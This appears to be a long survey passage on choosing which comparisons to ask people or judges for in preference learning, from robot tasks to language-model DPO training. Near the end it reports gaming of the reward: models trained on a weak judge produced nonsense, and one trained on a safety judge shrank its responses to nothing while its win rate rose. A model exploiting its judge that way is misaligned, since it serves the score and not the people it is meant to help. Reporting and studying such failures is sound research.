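On six simulated walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, the full method learned more from the same number of answers than PEBBLE and SURF, two earlier systems that select queries by disagreement. The method also drew half of the agent's practice data from recent trajectories and cut each answered comparison into 20 shorter ones. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, recent comparisons helped on their own, but the best results also required the change in practice data.

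An agent that asks only about its current behaviour might never learn about anything better. Hu and colleagues tested this by taking 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole buffer, and performance fell. But old trajectories contain better behaviour only by chance, so the test doesn't settle what would happen if those comparisons showed new behaviour instead.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem doesn't affect systems that always draw comparisons from fresh behaviour. But those systems need far more practice because they can't reuse old data.

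### Comparing the same stage of a task

Recent behaviour can still make poor comparisons. To open a window, a robot arm must first grasp the handle and then pull it. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAIR* that comparing a clip of the arm reaching for the handle with one of it pulling wastes an answer, because the robot never has to choose between the two. When they showed people clips from successful attempts, people tended to prefer whichever came later in the task. Such an answer shows that pulling is closer to success than reaching, but not how to do either well.

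In a simple model with 100 stages and five actions in each, ranking the actions within every stage takes at most 700 error-free comparisons, seven per stage. Ranking all 500 combinations of stage and action takes at least 3,700 in the worst case, and most of the extra comparisons don't help determine what the robot should do.

The system isn't given the stage boundaries, so it estimates how hard it is to get from one state to another under the current policy, and treats states that are easy to reach from each other as belonging to the same stage. It then scores each pair of clips by multiplying two terms, one that is higher when the clips are closer in this sense and one that is higher when the reward networks disagree more. The table shows how often the robot opened a door.

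| Comparisons answered | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

At the low end, with 500 comparisons, results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points. STAIR also beat the method of Hu and colleagues on the multi-stage tasks. A program answered the comparisons by adding up the true reward, so clips from different stages were no harder to compare than any others. STAIR's advantage must therefore come from more useful answers, and it might be larger when people do the comparing. In a separate test, people judged that STAIR's pairs showed the same stage more often than PEBBLE's did.

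Clips from the same stage can look too alike. *SENIOR* (2025) describes a method that selects pairs with clearly different motion, so people can compare them easily. Clips from the same stage can still meet this criterion, since two arms can reach for the same handle in visibly different ways.

### Training new policies to compare

Choosing queries carefully can't help if the pool contains nothing worth comparing. An agent that keeps adjusting one policy tends to produce trajectories that resemble its earlier ones. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a new policy from scratch each time the reward estimate changes, and asks people to compare a trajectory from the new policy with one from an earlier policy. A second network learns from "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs people can judge. *DAPPER* uses these predictions to choose the pairs and to reward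 each new policy for being easy to tell apart from the old ones.

To find out how different two policies have to be for people to choose between them, the researchers showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, along with a video of the target behaviour. The robot's height and tilt varied between videos. When the two videos in a pair were about equally far from the target, people answered "can't decide" around 60% of the time. Once the difference in distance was large enough, everyone chose correctly. Even when the difference was small, more than 80% of the choices people made were correct.

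The main experiments used a simulated annotator with thresholds based on this study. Under the strictest threshold, the full method reached the target with the fewest answers, and a reduced version needed more than three times as many. The standard method, which compares trajectories from a single policy, hadn't reached the target after 2,000 answers.

This method takes a lot of computation. Each new policy trains on about 4.9 million simulated steps, and a person then answers only ten questions, which takes around 70 seconds in total. That makes sense in a fast simulator but would be much harder to justify on a physical robot, where *UBP2* (2026) instead tries to limit practice as well as answers, by learning a model of the world and exploring where that model and the reward are uncertain. Although Kadokawa and colleagues describe their questions as comparisons of policies, the person sees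 only one trajectory from each, so a policy can win because of one lucky run.

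## Diversity across a batch of questions

*DAPPER* is one of many systems that work in batches, sending out several choice queries before any answer comes back. Suppose a system needs 60 answers, each answer takes five seconds, and the system takes 30 seconds to update its belief and choose the next questions. Asking one question at a time takes 35 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the system. Six batches of ten take eight minutes with one person answering, and three and a half minutes with ten people answering in parallel.

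The disadvantage is that the tenth question in a batch can't make use of the nine answers before it.

### Why the best questions repeat each other

In *APReL*, a software library for preference learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh warn that scoring every question separately and taking the top k fills a batch with nearly identical questions. Scores usually change gradually as the options change, so the questions most similar to the best one score almost as well.

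For example, a customer may want economy or power, and may prefer a manual or an automatic gearbox. The dealer thinks all four combinations are equally likely, and can ask two of these questions:

- Question 1 compares the hatchback with the sports car.
- Question 2 compares the hatchback with a slightly less powerful sports car.
- Question 3 compares two saloons that differ only in their gearbox.

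Customers answer questions 1 and 2 correctly 90% of the time and question 3 correctly 85% of the time. The information gain is 0.53 bits for each of the first two questions and 0.39 bits for the third.

| Batch | Sum of separate gains (bits) | Gain from both answers together (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The two top-scoring questions make the worst batch. Once the customer has answered question 1, question 2 adds only 0.21 bits, which come from checking the first answer for a mistake. If customers never made mistakes, question 2 would add nothing. A dealer who asked one question at a time would notice this and ask about the gearbox next.

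### Scoring the batch as a whole

The most direct remedy is to use the last column of the table. The joint information gain of a batch is the expected fall in uncertainty once all k answers are known:

I(S₁, …, Sₖ) = H(w) − Σ P(r₁, …, rₖ) H(w | r₁, …, rₖ)

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) use this score in *BatchBALD* to choose which images a person should label. They tested it on handwritten digits, after adding two slightly altered copies of every image to the pool. With batches of ten, choosing the images with the highest individual scores worked worse than choosing at random, while the joint score still worked well. Without the copies, selecting by the joint score typically took 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 when selecting by individual scores.

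Scoring every possible batch is impractical because there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200. Kirsch and colleagues build a batch greedily, adding one item at a time, which in this case means scoring only 1,955 batches. Joint information has diminishing returns for a fixed list of questions, so the greedy batch gets at least 63% of the best possible score.

Calculating each score also requires averaging over every possible pattern of answers. Ten comparisons have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, but ten images of digits have 10¹⁰. Kirsch and colleagues therefore calculate the score exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch and estimate it from 10,000 random patterns for the rest.

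Joint scoring doesn't always prevent repetition. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives a simple classification problem in which joint scoring picks similar points, and attributes this to noise in the labels. The same can happen in the car dealer example. If customers answered the gearbox question correctly only 75% of the time, it would add 0.19 bits, less than the 0.21 bits from repeating the question about power. Repetition is then the right choice under the response model, but only because the model treats errors in the two answers about power as independent. A customer who misread the first question may well misread its near-copy in the same way.

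### Clustering and elimination

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, avoid joint scores and use distance between questions instead. They describe a comparison of x with y by the difference in features, ψ = φ(x) − φ(y), because under a weighted-sum utility the answer depends only on this difference. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate 500,000 random comparisons and score each one separately. (They used volume removal, and later work used information gain.)
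2. Keep the 200 with the highest scores.
3. Choose ten of these that are far apart.
4. Collect the ten answers, update the belief and return to scoring.

They tried three methods for the third step. *Medoid selection* sorts the 200 questions into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. *Boundary medoid selection* first discards every question in the interior of the cloud of points, so the remaining ones lie farther apart. *Successive elimination* finds the two closest questions, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

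The dealer's three questions, with features for economy, power and a manual gearbox, are ψ₁ = (0.6, −0.7, 0), ψ₂ = (0.6, −0.6, 0) and ψ₃ = (0, 0, 1). Questions 1 and 2 are 0.1 apart, while question 3, about the gearbox, is at least 1.3 from both. Successive elimination therefore removes question 1 or 2 and keeps question 3.

The distance between two questions only roughly indicates how much information they share. Swapping the hatchback and the sports car reverses the sign of ψ, which puts the same question on the opposite side of the space. Doubling ψ also moves a question far away, although someone who never makes mistakes would answer it the same way.

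Bıyık and Sadigh prove that successive elimination removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks k ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where k is the batch size. For batches of ten and ε = 0.1, that is about 23 times as many. The proof relies on only the best question in each batch, so it applies equally to taking the top ten questions and gives no reason to prefer a diverse batch.

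### Coresets

A *coreset* is a small selection that represents a whole pool. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) chooses one by solving the *k-center problem*, which means picking the k points that minimize the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen point. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from its nearest chosen or labelled point. The resulting largest distance is at most twice the minimum possible.

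Covering the space of questions doesn't ensure that the questions are worth asking. Starting from question 1, this algorithm would add the gearbox question. But if the pool also has a question about two cars that differ only in colour, which the customer doesn't care about, and colour is added as a fourth feature, then the colour and gearbox questions are equally far from question 1. The algorithm is therefore equally likely to choose either.

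### Determinantal point processes

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, combine score and distance in one formula. A *determinantal point process* (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets that gives low probability to sets with similar members. It starts from a table L with a row and a column for every question:

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ, where Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

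Here qᵢ is the question's separate score, and S is 1 for identical questions and close to 0 for distant ones. The probability of a batch A is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to its questions, det(L_A). For two questions, this is

det = LᵢᵢLⱼⱼ − LᵢⱼLⱼᵢ = qᵢ² qⱼ² (1 − Sᵢⱼ²)

The first part rewards high scores and the second penalises similarity. Geometrically, each question is an arrow whose length is its score. The determinant for two questions is the square of the area of the parallelogram their arrows span, which is small when the arrows point almost the same way, even if both are long.

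The table applies this to the dealer's questions, with information gain as the score and σ = 0.5.

| Pair | Similarity S | Determinant | Chance of selection | Chance if similarity is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 3.5% | 48% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 48% | 26% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 48% | 26% |

The question about colour has a score of zero, so every batch that contains it has a determinant of zero.

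The designer can adjust the balance with two exponents. The probability of a pair is then proportional to (qᵢqⱼ)^2γ (1 − Sᵢⱼ²)^α, where a higher γ gives more weight to the scores and a higher α gives more weight to diversity. (This γ is neither the discount factor nor the rationality parameter.)

Bıyık and colleagues look for the most probable batch instead of drawing one at random. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so they start with the highest-scoring question and repeatedly add whichever one raises the determinant most. They also give a slower search with a better guarantee, but for a batch of k questions, the determinant is only guaranteed to be at least 1/eᵏ of the best possible, or about 1/22,000 for a batch of ten. This bound is so weak that the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

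### How the methods compare

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* tests all of these except coresets. On each of five simulated tasks, 100 artificial users answered six batches of ten comparisons, or nine batches on the hardest task. The DPP method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on the fifth, landing a spacecraft. Successive elimination came second overall, followed by a direct search for joint information, boundary medoids, medoids, and finally taking the top-scoring questions.

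The direct search was random and had a strict time limit, and the experiment didn't include the greedy version from *BatchBALD*, so the direct search's third place is weak evidence about joint scoring. The simulated users also never made mistakes, which favours spreading questions out, because a near-copy of a question adds almost no information when the first answer is certain to be right.

Once the system has a shortlist, the scores may not matter much. In the 2019 experiments, Bıyık and colleagues tuned γ separately for each task and chose 0 for the driving task, so the method ignored the scores of the shortlisted questions and considered only the distances between them. They found that γ had only a slight effect on any task.

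Bıyık and Sadigh also tried successive elimination on ten people, who each answered 150 questions for a driving task and 150 for a tossing task. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. They didn't try any other method on these people, so the study shows that batches can work with real answers, but it doesn't show that diverse batches work better.

### Batch size, answers and computing time

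The table shows how many seconds Bıyık and Sadigh needed, on average, to produce each question.

| Task | One at a time | Batches of ten, successive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5.5 |
| Mountain car | 96 | 3.8 |
| Tossing | 149 | 3.9 |
| Lunar lander | 177 | 4.1 |
| Swimming | 189 | 4.1 |

At these speeds, generating 60 questions about swimming would take more than three hours one at a time and about four minutes in batches. Batches of ten can reduce repeated calculations by at most a factor of ten, but the batch methods were 14 to 46 times faster. The rest of the speedup comes from the one-at-a-time method designing new trajectories for each question, while the batch methods chose from a pool prepared in advance. A system that picked single questions from the same pool would be faster than the times in the middle column.

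Asking questions in batches yields less information per answer. On an artificial task in which the features could vary freely, asking one question at a time yielded more information from the same number of answers than any batch method. It did worse on the tossing and lander tasks, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to its search for new trajectories getting stuck.

They suggest using small batches at first, when each answer changes the belief most, and larger ones later. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on neural-network reward models by halving or doubling the size of the first batches while keeping the total number of answers the same. Neither schedule was much better than equal batches on most tasks.

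### The B-Pref benchmark

*B-Pref* is a set of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks for comparing preference-learning methods. Six artificial teachers answer the queries, and five of them each have a fault that real people might have.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the logistic model with a rationality parameter of 1 |
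| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get 65% of the total weight. The thresholds for "poor" and "close" rise as the robot improves, so the teachers become stricter.

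The Mistake and Stochastic teachers often led to poor performance. The Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the oracle on the hardest walking task, which used a four-legged robot. The oracle has to choose between two clips even when the difference between them is tiny.

Lee and colleagues used the four-legged robot to compare ways of choosing questions for PEBBLE, with 1,000 or 2,000 answers in ten batches. *Uniform* selection picked pairs of clips at random. *Uncertainty-based* selection picked the pairs on which three networks disagreed most or, with a single network, the pairs whose answers were most uncertain. *Coverage-based* selection used the greedy coreset algorithm. *Hybrid* selection shortlisted the most uncertain pairs and then applied the coreset algorithm to them.

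Uncertainty-based selection performed best. Coverage was no better than choosing at random and took longer, and combining it with uncertainty didn't improve on uncertainty alone. With the Equal teacher, the uncertain pairs produced more ties than the others, yet the robot still learned more from them.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict Bıyık and Sadigh's. Bıyık and Sadigh measured distance with a few hand-chosen features. Lee and colleagues joined all the robot's states from both clips, and two clips can differ greatly in joint positions without differing in anything the teacher cares about. Their distance also depends on which clip comes first, although they expected this to matter little. The amount of redundancy may have differed too. A shortlist of 200 from 500,000 is the top 0.04%, and questions that score so highly are likely to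 resemble each other. A less extreme selection leaves less repetition to remove. The most cautious reading is that diversity helps when the top questions overlap and the system can measure that overlap by the differences people care about.

### Later results in robot learning

Kaufmann and colleagues call diversity especially important when a system asks many questions, but note that researchers rarely select diverse batches because of the computation required. Some recent systems still don't select for diversity, including *UBP2*, which scores each pair of clips separately and takes the top K. Others use diversity as one of several criteria. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DUO selects pairs that are informative, diverse and close to the robot's current behaviour.

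*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, casts some doubt on the importance of careful selection. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times the size needed was only modestly better than choosing pairs at random. The amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered much more, so a designer with a fixed number of answers may gain more from adjusting clip length than from improving the selection rule.

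*SENIOR* selects pairs by how clearly their motion differs, and its results suggest that uncertainty isn't the only useful criterion. Adding the full method to PEBBLE raised average success on six robot-arm tasks from 53% to 86%. The method also rewards the robot for exploring states that people seem to like, so better questions account for only part of the gain. A program that made no mistakes answered the questions, so the gain can't come from easier questions reducing wrong answers.

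*PB2* (2025) addresses repetition before selection begins. According to the paper, the networks in an ensemble can become too similar, which makes their disagreement a poor guide to the system's uncertainty. The method trains several policies at once and rewards each for visiting states that a separate network can attribute to that policy. It then asks people to compare clips from different policies, so a batch can contain clearly different behaviours even if the system selects the clips at random.

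## Choosing which language-model responses to compare

A language model can write ten responses to a prompt in seconds, whereas a robot has to act before it has anything new to show. The pool of candidates is therefore whatever the designer chooses to generate. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) say the usual practice is to generate a few responses to each prompt and label either one pair or every pair. They recommend generating many responses and asking people to compare only the most informative pairs, because responses cost much less than human labels.

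The learner now has to pick a prompt as well as the responses. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts give 45 pairs per prompt, or 22,500 possible comparisons. The reward model is usually a large neural network, and the judge is often another language model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a language model to score responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10 when training LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of models. The developers then trained on the best and worst responses to each prompt if the best scored above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2.

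The answers are easy to guess, so this practice seems wasteful by the standards of the earlier sections. It makes more sense given how a language model learns from a comparison.

### A pair as a question and as an example

In the older training method, developers fit a reward model to the answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's responses score higher. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues explain, the ideal result of the older method would reveal the reward behind it:

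r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt. DPO treats the rest of the formula as the model's *implicit reward* and adjusts the model until these rewards fit the answers under the logistic model.

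Suppose training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, so the model predicts a 53% chance that the judge will prefer the first response. If the judge does, DPO raises that response's probability further and lowers the other's. The size of this update is proportional to 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, the predicted probability that the judge would prefer the second response.

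Each pair therefore provides both evidence of what the judge likes and, in the preferred response, an example of what to write. When the choice is obvious, it adds little evidence, but the preferred response can still be a good example if the model rarely writes anything as good.

### Ranking several responses

The system can also ask the judge to rank k responses. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so an error-free ranking provides up to 4.6 bits, compared with 2 bits for picking the best of four and 1 bit for comparing two. The logistic model extends to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best of all four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

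A ranking of eight responses implies 28 pairwise preferences but contains at most 15.3 bits of information, so a learner that counts it as 28 independent answers will be overconfident. A judge who makes no mistakes can always sort four responses with five comparisons, so asking for a ranking of four saves time only if it is faster than five comparisons.

*RENEW* (2026) describes a test of group size on a different task, learning to predict how an environment will change after an action. The researchers compared the best of K candidates with each of the others, using a budget of 10,000 labels. The budget allowed 156 training updates with K = 2 but only 22 with K = 8. Having fewer updates outweighed the benefit of larger groups, though smaller batches would have allowed more updates.

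A model that scores each response separately needs only one score per response, and those scores can then be used to compare any pair. Researchers who compare selection methods therefore have to decide what counts as one label. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) counts each judgment on each objective, such as helpfulness or safety, as one label. The paper concedes that this would be the wrong unit if a judge could assess every objective at once.

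### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Statisticians measure how much a comparison reveals about the weights by its *Fisher information*. Take a single feature with weight w, let d be the difference in that feature between two responses, and let p be the probability that the judge prefers a particular one of them. Under the logistic model, with a rationality parameter of 1,

information = p(1 − p)d², where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wd))

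The information from separate comparisons adds up. After many comparisons, the variance of the estimate of w is roughly 1 divided by the total information, so a total of 100 gives a standard error of about 0.1.

The factor d² is large when a small change in w would noticeably change the prediction. The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the answer is. It equals 0.25 when the judge is equally likely to pick either response, 0.09 when the judge would pick one of them 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a predictable question to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

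With one feature, the two factors conflict because a larger difference makes the answer more predictable. The best compromise is wd = 2.4, at which the judge picks the better response 92% of the time. Near-ties are worth choosing only when there are several features, because two responses can then differ greatly while their advantages cancel out, as when one is much more thorough and the other much clearer.

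With several features, the information is a matrix, p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ, where Δφ lists the differences between the two responses. *D-optimal design* selects the comparisons that give the sum of these matrices the largest determinant. This makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible, because its volume shrinks in proportion to the square root of the determinant. If M is the information so far, one more comparison multiplies the determinant by

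1 + p(1 − p) Δφᵀ M⁻¹ Δφ

When the belief is close to a normal distribution, half the logarithm of this factor is approximately the information gain.

In the table, the current estimate gives thoroughness and clarity a weight of 2 each, and M starts as the identity matrix.

| Pair | Difference in thoroughness, clarity | Estimated reward gap | p(1 − p) | Determinant multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
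| Near-copies | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.005 |
| Different but equally good | 1, −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| One better on both features | 1, 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 1.035 |

D-optimal design picks the pair whose responses have different features but the same estimated reward. It also discourages repetition, since repeating the comparison would multiply the determinant by only 1.33. Even so, if the estimated weights stayed the same, the design would choose this comparison 27 times before switching to the pair in which one response is better on both features.

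Fisher information also helps choose annotators. If annotator j has rationality parameter γⱼ, the information includes a factor of γⱼ², so doubling γⱼ quadruples the information from comparing two responses with equal rewards. But when the reward gap is 1, an annotator with γ = 8 provides only about a tenth as much information as one with γ = 1, because the more reliable annotator's answer is almost certain. The most reliable annotators should therefore get the pairs with the closest rewards. Liu and colleagues describe using D-optimal design to choose the comparison and the annotator together.

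For a neural network, researchers usually treat only the last layer as uncertain, as Lindner and colleagues did, and use its inputs as the features. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good this approximation is.

### Testing D-optimal design

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, a rule selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates, and an existing reward model provided the preference labels. The researchers then retrained a small network on all the labels collected so far.

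The new reward model ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 unseen prompts and was scored on the accuracy of its ranking and the quality of its top choice. Two versions of D-optimal design, one of which took earlier answers into account, performed best across models, datasets and batch sizes. Their results also varied less between runs, and improved with smaller batches. Retraining on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes.

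One of the other rules picked the pairs closest in predicted reward, and another maximised the determinant using the features alone. Both did worse, which suggests that D-optimal design benefits from combining the two factors.

Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so Shen and colleagues scored each pair by how much the determinant for the whole pool would change if that pair counted slightly less. They then took the highest-scoring pairs. This shortcut protects less against repetition than an exact search would, because two near-copies can both score highly.

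In the experiment, comparing responses to different prompts helped every rule. A reward model can score a recipe and some tax advice on the same scale, but a person might struggle to say which answer is better. The experiment evaluated only the reward model, so it doesn't show that D-optimal questions would produce a better language model.

### The case for near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun argue that D-optimal design still wastes answers. To predict which response in each pair is better, a learner needs only the sign of the reward difference. Suppose it estimates the difference for one pair as 3, give or take 2, and for another as 0.2, give or take 0.8. The larger difference is less certain but clearly positive, so there is little point in asking about it. The smaller one could go either way. Their simpler method picks the pair with the highest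 value of

margin of error − |estimated reward difference|

This gives −1 for the pair with the larger difference and 0.6 for the other. The method favors near-ties, but only where the learner is still uncertain.

Zhao and Jun show how many answers this can save when there are d unrelated pairs, one with a tiny reward difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed is proportional to d/ε² for a method that reduces uncertainty evenly and to d + 1/ε² for theirs. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

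Zhao and Jun then tested the method on human preferences that Anthropic had already collected, using a weighted sum of fixed features from a small Gemma model. Over 50 runs, the method predicted unseen preferences better on average than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. D-optimal design started well but improved slowly. They attribute this to D-optimal design ignoring the answers, although the version they describe uses the answers to estimate p.

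The method that always chose the closest pair, regardless of how certain the difference was, started slowly on the human data but nearly caught up with the other methods. It did much worse than they did in an artificial test where the close pairs all differed in the same direction, because it kept selecting pairs that differed in that direction and gathered too little information about the others.

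The new method's reward models also chose better responses from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

### The case for large gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They used 30 models to generate responses to about 60,000 prompts, and a group of small networks to predict each response's reward and its uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two responses to each prompt. A language model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the one with the higher average score was labelled as preferred. They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

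Three of the rules come from research on *duelling bandits*, which studies how to find good options by comparing two at a time. The table shows the average improvement on four language-model benchmarks, from a starting score of 0.506, and the improvement on a reward-model benchmark, from 0.290. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the first measure and below 0.02 on the second as noise.

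| Rule | Pair it selects | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (duelling bandit) | The two whose comparison is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (duelling bandit) | The favourites of two reward functions drawn from the belief | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (duelling bandit) | A reliably strong response and its toughest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
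| MaxMin | The best and worst after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | The favourite under one draw and the least favourite under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter model's response, labelled as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

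The duelling-bandit rules did worse than random selection at improving the language model. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found strong responses but compared them with other strong responses. Such pairs would suit a system whose users read both answers, like the shops in earlier sections, but they gave the model few examples of the difference between good and bad responses. The new large-gap rules produced a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000.

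DeltaQwen doesn't use a judge, so its success with DPO can't come from learning a judge's preferences. This success shows how useful a pair can be purely as an example. The same pairs produced a poor reward model, presumably because the responses always came from the same two models.

DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model, so the results don't support a simple rule that near-ties are best for reward models and large gaps for language models. However, DeltaUCB uses uncertainty as well as predicted quality, and Melikidze and colleagues didn't test D-optimal design or a rule like Zhao and Jun's. More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's lead over random selection on the language-model benchmarks came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the responses. Its lead on grade-school mathematics was much smaller, with an improvement of 0.055 compared with 0.024 for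 random selection.

Some researchers look for pairs between these extremes. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) scores each pair by multiplying the quality gap by the probability that the current model gives to the wrong answer. A pair with a gap of 4 that the model already gets right with probability 0.95 scores 0.2, while a pair with a gap of 1 that it gets wrong with probability 0.8 scores 0.8. The score is close to the size of the update that DPO would make, so it favours pairs the model can still learn from.

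Han and colleagues instead start from the quality of the final language model. They prove that, for DPO, the choice of comparisons affects this quality through a single information matrix, which measures how well the answers determine the parameters that matter for it. In tests on artificial problems, film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, models learned more from comparisons chosen by their designs than from the same number chosen by common selection rules. The theory assumes that DPO finds the best fit to all the answers, but developers often stop after one or two passes through the data. This may be why obvious but instructive pairs help more in practice than the theory suggests.

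### Choosing prompts by how much their responses vary

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts instead of pairs in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, they generate several responses, use a reward model to predict the preference probability for every pair of responses, and calculate the variance of these probabilities. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" has low preference variance because nearly all the answers to it are equally good.

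Preference variance depends on the rewards of all the responses, not just the largest gap between them. If two of a prompt's four responses have a reward of 3 and the other two have a reward of 0, the preference variance is 0.137. If only one has a reward of 3 and the other three have a reward of 0, the variance falls to 0.102, although the largest gap is still 3.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth would halve the limit. The proof uses the variance under the model's own implicit rewards, which are all zero when training begins. Taken literally, the bound would then be zero, and the model could not learn anything from an outside judge. A second theorem links the bound to the reward model used in practice, but it adds error terms that can be large. The experiments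 are better evidence for the method than these proofs.

They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. Each prompt was paired with the best and worst of its generated responses, so the experiment tested whether prompt selection helps when the reward gaps are already large. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the high-variance half of one dataset gave a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.9% for a random half. On another dataset, the figures were 36.2% and 33.6%. Choosing high-variance prompts also beat choosing those with the largest reward gap, usually by one or two percentage points.

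In another test, training on the top 10% of prompts gave an adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues didn't try a random 10%, so the improvement might have come partly from using less data. The labels in the dataset, UltraFeedback, came from a language model, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human.

### When random selection does as well

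*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from careful selection in online DPO, where the current model keeps generating new responses for a judge to compare. Its selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

The rule builds on a 2024 method by William Muldrew and colleagues. Shen and colleagues also describe that method as choosing pairs with large gaps, but *CoAct* (2026) describes its "preference certainty" score as a way to find the *least* certain pairs. Results for "active preference learning" can therefore refer to opposite rules.

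Oh and colleagues tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on UltraFeedback. They gave both methods the same label budget and 625 training steps. The table shows some harmlessness results, averaged over three runs. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version. The accuracy change is an average over seven general benchmarks, in percentage points.

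| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | Llama, 3B | 77% | 73% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork, 8B | Qwen, 1.7B | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Skywork, 8B | Gemma, 2B | 74% | 73% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama, 3B | 86% | 79% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen, 1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
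| GPT-5-mini | Gemma, 2B | 69% | 65% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection produced a higher win rate than careful selection for all three models, though careful selection preserved more of their general ability. DeBERTa, a weaker judge, often rewarded nonsense. One model trained on its judgments responded to a question about naphthalene, a chemical, with a remark about an election. With Beaver, a safety-focused judge, a Gemma model's responses shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, while the model's win rate rose above 70%.

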